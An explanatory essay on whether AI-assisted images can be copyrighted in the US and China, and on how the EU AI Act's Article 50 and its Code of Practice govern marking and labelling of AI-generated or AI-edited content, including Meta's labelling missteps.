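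The Copyright Office compares repeated prompting to rolling dice again, not to Jackson Pollock's painting. It said that Pollock couldn't predict where every drop would land, but he chose the colours and layers and moved his own body to apply the paint. It also considers effort irrelevant, since the Supreme Court held in 1991 that copyright rewards originality and not hard work. This explains how a work with ten minutes of inpainting could be registered when one made with 624 prompts was refused.

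Prompting also differs from painting, where each brushstroke adds to what is already on the canvas. The U.S. Copyright Office argues that nothing shows Allen's first 623 prompts affected how Midjourney processed the last one, and that he could only accept or reject each picture as a whole. This slightly understates his role, because the variations he requested were based on an earlier picture, though most of his prompts did start afresh.

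The difference is easy to count. If a tool offers $k$ candidates in each of $n$ rounds, the number of possible final pictures is

$$k\,n \ \text{ when every round starts afresh,} \qquad k^{\,n} \ \text{ when every round builds on the last}$$

Leaving aside the variations, Allen chose from 624 × 4 = 2,496 pictures. Someone who makes 35 inpainting edits and picks between only two candidates each time is choosing among about 34 billion possible results, and also decides where to make each edit. These figures don't measure creativity, and many of the 34 billion results would look almost the same. They also leave out what Allen learned from earlier attempts. Still, they show that the distinction between fresh prompts and inpainting is less artificial than its critics claim.

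The same reasoning creates a problem for the Office when people edit by conversation. A user can tell a chatbot to move the lamp to the left, make the coat green, and then remove the second chair, and each instruction changes the existing picture. In its court filing, the Office expressly set aside models released since early 2025 that offer some ability to edit in plain English, so a ruling against Allen might settle little for people who use these tools. A long series of specific edits looks more like Keirsey's inpainting than Allen's prompting, provided the user, not the model, chose the individual elements.

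### A Beijing court's different answer

In November 2023 the Beijing Internet Court held in *Li v. Liu* that copyright protected a picture made with Stable Diffusion and that the user was the picture's author. He had selected more than 150 prompts and then made further adjustments. The court thought this process showed his "intellectual achievements" and personal expression.

The Chinese and American approaches both require a human author, but they differ on whether choosing prompts can make someone the author. The Beijing court found creative decisions in the user's selections and adjustments, while the U.S. Copyright Office would see only ideas and effort, neither of which copyright protects. The Chinese approach fits the way people work with image tools, but it could give someone rights over details they never chose. The Beijing decision isn't binding precedent, so other Chinese courts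 could disagree.

Some other countries don't fit on either side. Japanese guidelines from 2024 list the number of attempts and the user's selection among outputs as factors. British law protects computer-generated works that have no human author and gives the rights to whoever made the necessary arrangements, but no court had applied that rule to AI when the US Copyright Office published its report.

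### Separating human and AI contributions after many edits

Applicants for copyright registration in the United States must disclose any AI-generated material that is more than trivial and briefly describe what they contributed themselves. The U.S. Copyright Office argues that this isn't burdensome, because a few words such as "new artwork" and "some preexisting material" can be enough. The Office had registered hundreds of works containing AI-generated material by January 2025 and thousands by January 2026.

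The system relies heavily on applicants' honesty. The Office examines about half a million applications a year, and it learned that Allen had used Midjourney because the picture had become national news. Disclosure can also be disputed. Kashtanova said they had been open with the Office about how they made *Zarya*, but the Office disagreed, according to Morrison Foerster's *Copyright Office Denies Claim to Copyright in Generative AI Images*.

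An inaccurate application matters because courts presume that the facts in a registration certificate are correct. Courts can also invalidate a registration if the applicant knowingly claimed someone else's material, as a federal court in New Mexico did in 2023.

Describing each person's contribution becomes harder with every round of editing. Suppose an illustrator uploads her drawing of a street and has a tool repaint 20 areas, each covering a tenth of the picture. If the areas fall at random, the share of the drawing that the tool never touches is

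$$(1-0.1)^{20} \approx 0.12$$

About an eighth of her original lines would remain, but that fraction is a poor measure of her authorship. A repainted wall may still follow her perspective, and an untouched corner of empty pavement may contain nothing creative. The calculation wouldn't work at all with an editor that rebuilds the entire picture after each instruction.

If she then redraws one of the tool's windows by hand and has the tool smooth her lines, the window contains contributions from both. The Office could compare *Rose Enigma* with a single drawing, but to assess the street it might need to see every version in order, and few people keep those. Keirsey had a video of his whole process, which seems to have helped persuade the Office. Image software could save similar evidence automatically by storing each version with its mask and instruction, although an artist might not want to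 show a competitor her failed attempts.

When the illustrator applies for registration, the Copyright Office lets her exclude the AI-generated material with a brief disclaimer, without marking where it begins. If somebody later copies only the window, however, a court will have to decide whether that part was hers.

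## The European Union's labelling exemption for standard editing

Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act requires companies to tell the public when AI has created a picture from a written request or changed an existing one, whereas an American copyright applicant has to tell a government office what AI contributed to a work. Companies don't have to mark the result as AI-made if their software only assists with "standard editing" or doesn't substantially alter the supplied content or its meaning.

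### Hidden marks and visible labels

Article 50 gives different duties to *providers*, which supply AI systems under their own name, and *deployers*, which use them professionally. Providers must mark synthetic text, audio, images and video so that software can recognise it as AI-generated or manipulated. They mostly do this with provenance data, which can also help a service trace the origin of later uploads. The exemption for standard editing applies only to this marking duty.

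Deployers must tell people when a picture, video or recording is a deepfake. The Act defines a deepfake as AI-generated or manipulated content that resembles existing people, places, events or other things and that people would wrongly take to be genuine or true. The definition therefore covers both generation and transformation. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) interpret "existing" broadly enough to include anything that could plausibly exist. A realistic picture of an invented politician can be a deepfake, but a picture of an elephant driving a car can't.

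Deployers must also disclose AI-generated or manipulated text that they publish to inform the public on matters of public interest, unless a person has properly reviewed the text and someone takes editorial responsibility for it. A hidden watermark doesn't satisfy either of the deployer's duties, because people must be able to notice the disclosure without special software. Someone who edits pictures for purely personal reasons doesn't have to label them, although the provider of the tool may still have to mark them.

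These duties took effect on 2 August 2026, according to Euronews' *AI-generated label becomes mandatory in the EU for companies* (2026). The regulation that amended the AI Act had come into force on 27 July, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). It gave providers of generative systems already on the market until 2 December to start marking their output, but gave no extra time to providers of new systems or to deployers. A company that breaks these rules can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, or whichever is lower for smaller companies.

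### What "substantially alter" means

The European Commission describes standard editing as preparing existing content for publication without generating anything new, for example by correcting grammar or adjusting the format. An edit no longer counts as standard editing if it materially changes the content in a way that affects its "meaning, style or intent". Whether an edit substantially alters the content depends on similar factors, and the Commission expects companies to judge each case separately.

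The Act exempts systems that don't substantially alter "the input data" or its "semantics", meaning what the content conveys. It is unclear whether an edit must leave both largely intact or only one. Translating a letter replaces nearly every word but keeps the meaning. Erasing a knife from a man's hand may change less than 1% of a photograph but alters what it shows. These edits qualify only if leaving either the data or the meaning largely intact is enough.

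The Commission exempts translation but requires a mark when removing an object changes the meaning. It doesn't specify which exemption covers translation, though it may regard it as standard editing. Even so, its examples depend much more on whether the meaning changes than on how much data changes. It also exempts turning a colour photograph black and white, which alters almost every pixel. Changes of style complicate this pattern, because a watercolour version of the garden portrait would probably need a mark even though it still shows the same woman in the same garden.

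### Six edits

In the table, "settled" means only that the Commission has given a clear answer. Its guidelines aren't binding, and the EU's Court of Justice ultimately decides how to interpret the law.

| Edit | Must the provider mark it? | Must a professional user disclose it? | How settled is the answer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise removal | No | No | Settled, unless the tool invents important detail |
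| Replaced sky | Unclear | Usually not in an advertisement; yes if it misleads people about the news | Arguable |
| Removed bystander | If the removal changes the meaning | Not for an irrelevant passer-by | Depends on who the bystander was |
| Changed facial expression | Probably | If people would mistake it for a real reaction | Arguable for small changes |
| Translated text | No | Possibly, if nobody reviews it before publication | Settled for marking only |
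| Summary that drops a qualification | Yes | If it informs the public on a matter of public interest without proper review | Mostly settled |

Noise removal is on the Commission's list of exempt edits, as long as it doesn't change the meaning or substance of the content. Older software reduces noise by smoothing random variation between pixels. A generative tool asked to clean up a dark picture from a security camera may produce a readable number plate that the camera never recorded. The plate is new content, and calling the request noise removal shouldn't make it exempt.

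The list of exempt edits includes deleting or obscuring a background, but not replacing one. Putting a blue sky over a house in an estate agent's photo generates something new, so it doesn't fit the Commission's description of standard editing. The agent's software company could argue that the new sky doesn't substantially alter what the picture conveys. The agent probably doesn't need to add a label, because the Commission accepts that replacing a background for clearly aesthetic reasons has little effect on how people judge a product advertisement. A newspaper would create a deepfake if it replaced the smoke above a wildfire with the same blue sky.

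Whether removing a person from a photograph requires a label also depends on context. The Commission mentions removing a passer-by as an edit that may be too minor to create a deepfake, so a wedding photographer can erase a stranger without adding a label. Erasing a minister from a photograph of a meeting that he denies attending would require both a mark and a label. The tool performs the same operation on both pictures and usually cannot identify the person. The photographer or newspaper is much better placed to judge the context.

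The Commission requires a mark for "substantial facial modification", but says cosmetic adjustments may be too minor to create a deepfake. It doesn't give a changed expression as an example of either. An image edited to make a solemn politician grin at a funeral should have both a mark and a label, because it shows behaviour that never happened. Opening one person's eyes in a group portrait is closer to a cosmetic adjustment. Some phones do this by borrowing the face from another photograph taken a moment earlier, so the expression is real, although the group never looked exactly as the picture shows.

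OpenAI's transformation exception covers both translating and summarising, but the Commission requires providers to mark AI-generated summaries and not translated text. This distinction is reasonable because a summary requires the system to decide what to leave out. However, it has the odd result that a translation with a subtle mistake may not need a mark, even though a perfectly faithful summary does. The translation exemption doesn't cover dubbing a speech in a clone of the speaker's own voice, because synthesising a specific person's voice requires a mark.

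Suppose a town council approves a new road on condition that the national government pays half the cost, and an AI summary says only that the council approved the road. The provider has to mark the summary, with or without the condition. If a newspaper publishes it, the newspaper must also disclose that AI wrote it, unless somebody has reviewed its substance and checked its facts, rather than just correcting the spelling. But an editor could confirm that the council approved the road and publish the summary without a label, even though it omits the condition.

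A publisher may have to disclose that AI translated a text, even though the provider of the translation tool doesn't have to mark its output. The Commission's examples of texts covered by the exception for human review include an article that a person reviewed after AI helped translate it. The article would need that exception only if the duty to disclose could otherwise apply. A website that automatically translates political news and publishes it unread may therefore not be exempt.

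### From two categories to an optional word

The EU also has a voluntary Code of Practice on how to mark and label AI content, written by independent experts under Kalina Bontcheva and Anja Bechmann. Companies that sign it can show compliance by following it, while others have to show that their own methods are adequate.

The first draft, in December 2025, would have required deployers to divide the content they disclosed into two categories. According to the law firm Freshfields, "fully AI-generated" content contained no authentic human-made material, whereas "AI-assisted" content mixed human and AI contributions, as when someone removes an object from a photograph or applies a beauty filter. Ashurst, another law firm, gives pictures made from prompts as an example of fully AI-generated content.

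These categories roughly matched generation and transformation, and they had the same weakness. "AI-assisted" could describe both a portrait with slightly smoother skin and the picture that moves the woman from her garden to a railway platform in Lisbon. A viewer could not tell from the label whether the scene had taken place.

*Second Draft Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues, 2026) no longer required the categories. Bontcheva and colleagues explained in March that they had made anything beyond the Act's requirements voluntary and left the definitions and exceptions to the Commission's guidelines. The Act requires deployers to disclose that AI generated or manipulated the content, but not to specify which of the two.

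The final *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues, 2026), published in June, requires a visible "AI" icon or an equivalent label, but only encourages deployers to add "generated" or "modified". The EU offers free icons with each of these words and one with neither. In user tests across several member states, people found the icons with the extra word significantly more noticeable and clearer than those without it. The Code therefore has evidence in favour of the distinction but leaves it optional. About 190 organisations had signed by the end of July, according to the European Commission.

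The rules for hidden marks changed in a similar way. The March draft required metadata to record whether AI had generated the content or "whether it is AI-manipulated". The final version requires it to record "whether the content is AI-generated or manipulated", so a provider could use one flag for both. Pictures that people can share online generally need a watermark as well as metadata. Text in a chat window can't carry metadata, and Bontcheva and colleagues exempt text of fewer than 200 tokens (roughly 150 English words) from watermarking because current methods are unreliable at that length. The short summary of the council's decision could therefore have no mark, even though the Commission lists summaries among the outputs that need one.

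### Meta's labels on photographers' pictures

Meta had already had problems with labels that depend on the tool used. In May 2024 it began labelling pictures on Facebook, Instagram and Threads "Made with AI" if it detected industry-standard AI signals in their files. Photo-editing programs could add those signals after even a tiny AI edit.

Photographers complained that Meta was labelling their real photographs as AI-generated. PetaPixel found that removing a speck with Photoshop's generative tool could trigger the label, while removing it with an older tool did not. The former White House photographer Pete Souza found the label on his photograph of a basketball game and suspected that a cropping tool had caused it.

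In July 2024 Meta replaced its "Made with AI" label with "AI info" and acknowledged that its system had flagged minor retouching. The new label no longer misstated who had created the picture, but it was less informative. In September Meta moved the label into a menu on pictures that AI had only edited and kept it visible on pictures that AI had generated. This was fairer to photographers who had made small fixes, such as removing a speck, but it made the label harder to find on a real photograph with one deceptive change.

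Under the EU's rule, the provider doesn't have to mark a photo for dust removal, whichever tool the photographer uses. But the exemption applies to individual edits rather than whole systems, so a provider whose tool can both remove dust and add a crowd that wasn't there has to tell the two apart. The provider may find it simpler to mark everything, and the exemption allows this. The European Commission also suggests that large platforms can use hidden marks to decide what to label. If the marks use a single flag for both generation and manipulation, a platform could easily repeat Meta's mistake.

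Labelling every photograph edited with AI would make the labels much less useful. If a site had 300 photographs with harmless AI edits and ten with deceptive ones, all 310 would carry the label but only about 3% would be deceptive, so people would have good reason to start ignoring it.

### Small edits that mislead

However, a rule designed to spare photographers could miss the most misleading pictures. According to Cooley's *EU AI Act* (2025), the first draft of the Code addressed this by including "seemingly small AI-alterations" in its list of AI-assisted content. One example was a colour adjustment that changes someone's skin tone and with it the meaning of the picture. The Commission kept part of this idea in its guidelines, which require providers to mark a change to a person's skin colour or body shape, but not a minor colour correction.

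A small edit can be especially convincing because everything around it is true. Suppose a photograph of a man leaving a station measures 4,000 by 3,000 pixels, and the station clock fills a square of 100 by 100. Changing the time alters less than 0.1% of the picture but could destroy the man's alibi. Anyone who checks the building, the weather or the other passengers will find them real. A fully generated scene would give a sceptical viewer many more invented details to test.

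The Commission's film examples also show why the size of an edit is a poor guide to whether a film is a deepfake. Putting a generated city behind real actors doesn't make a film a deepfake, even if the city fills most of the screen. Making one actor's face look younger probably does, because the audience cares more about whether the performance is authentic than about the background.

This is a good reason to reject any exemption based on the share of pixels changed, but a weaker reason to label every AI edit, because the photograph with the altered clock would then have the same label as one with a speck removed. A label that described the change, such as "clock altered" or "dust removed", would be more useful than either approach because viewers could judge whether the edit mattered. Bontcheva and colleagues encourage deployers to say what AI has modified, such as a face, and plan a task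 force to explore an interactive label with such details.

Somebody who changes a clock in an image to deceive people is unlikely to describe the change honestly. Editing software could record the altered area automatically, so a viewer could find it even if the publisher said nothing. Under the Code, providers can choose whether to record that much detail.
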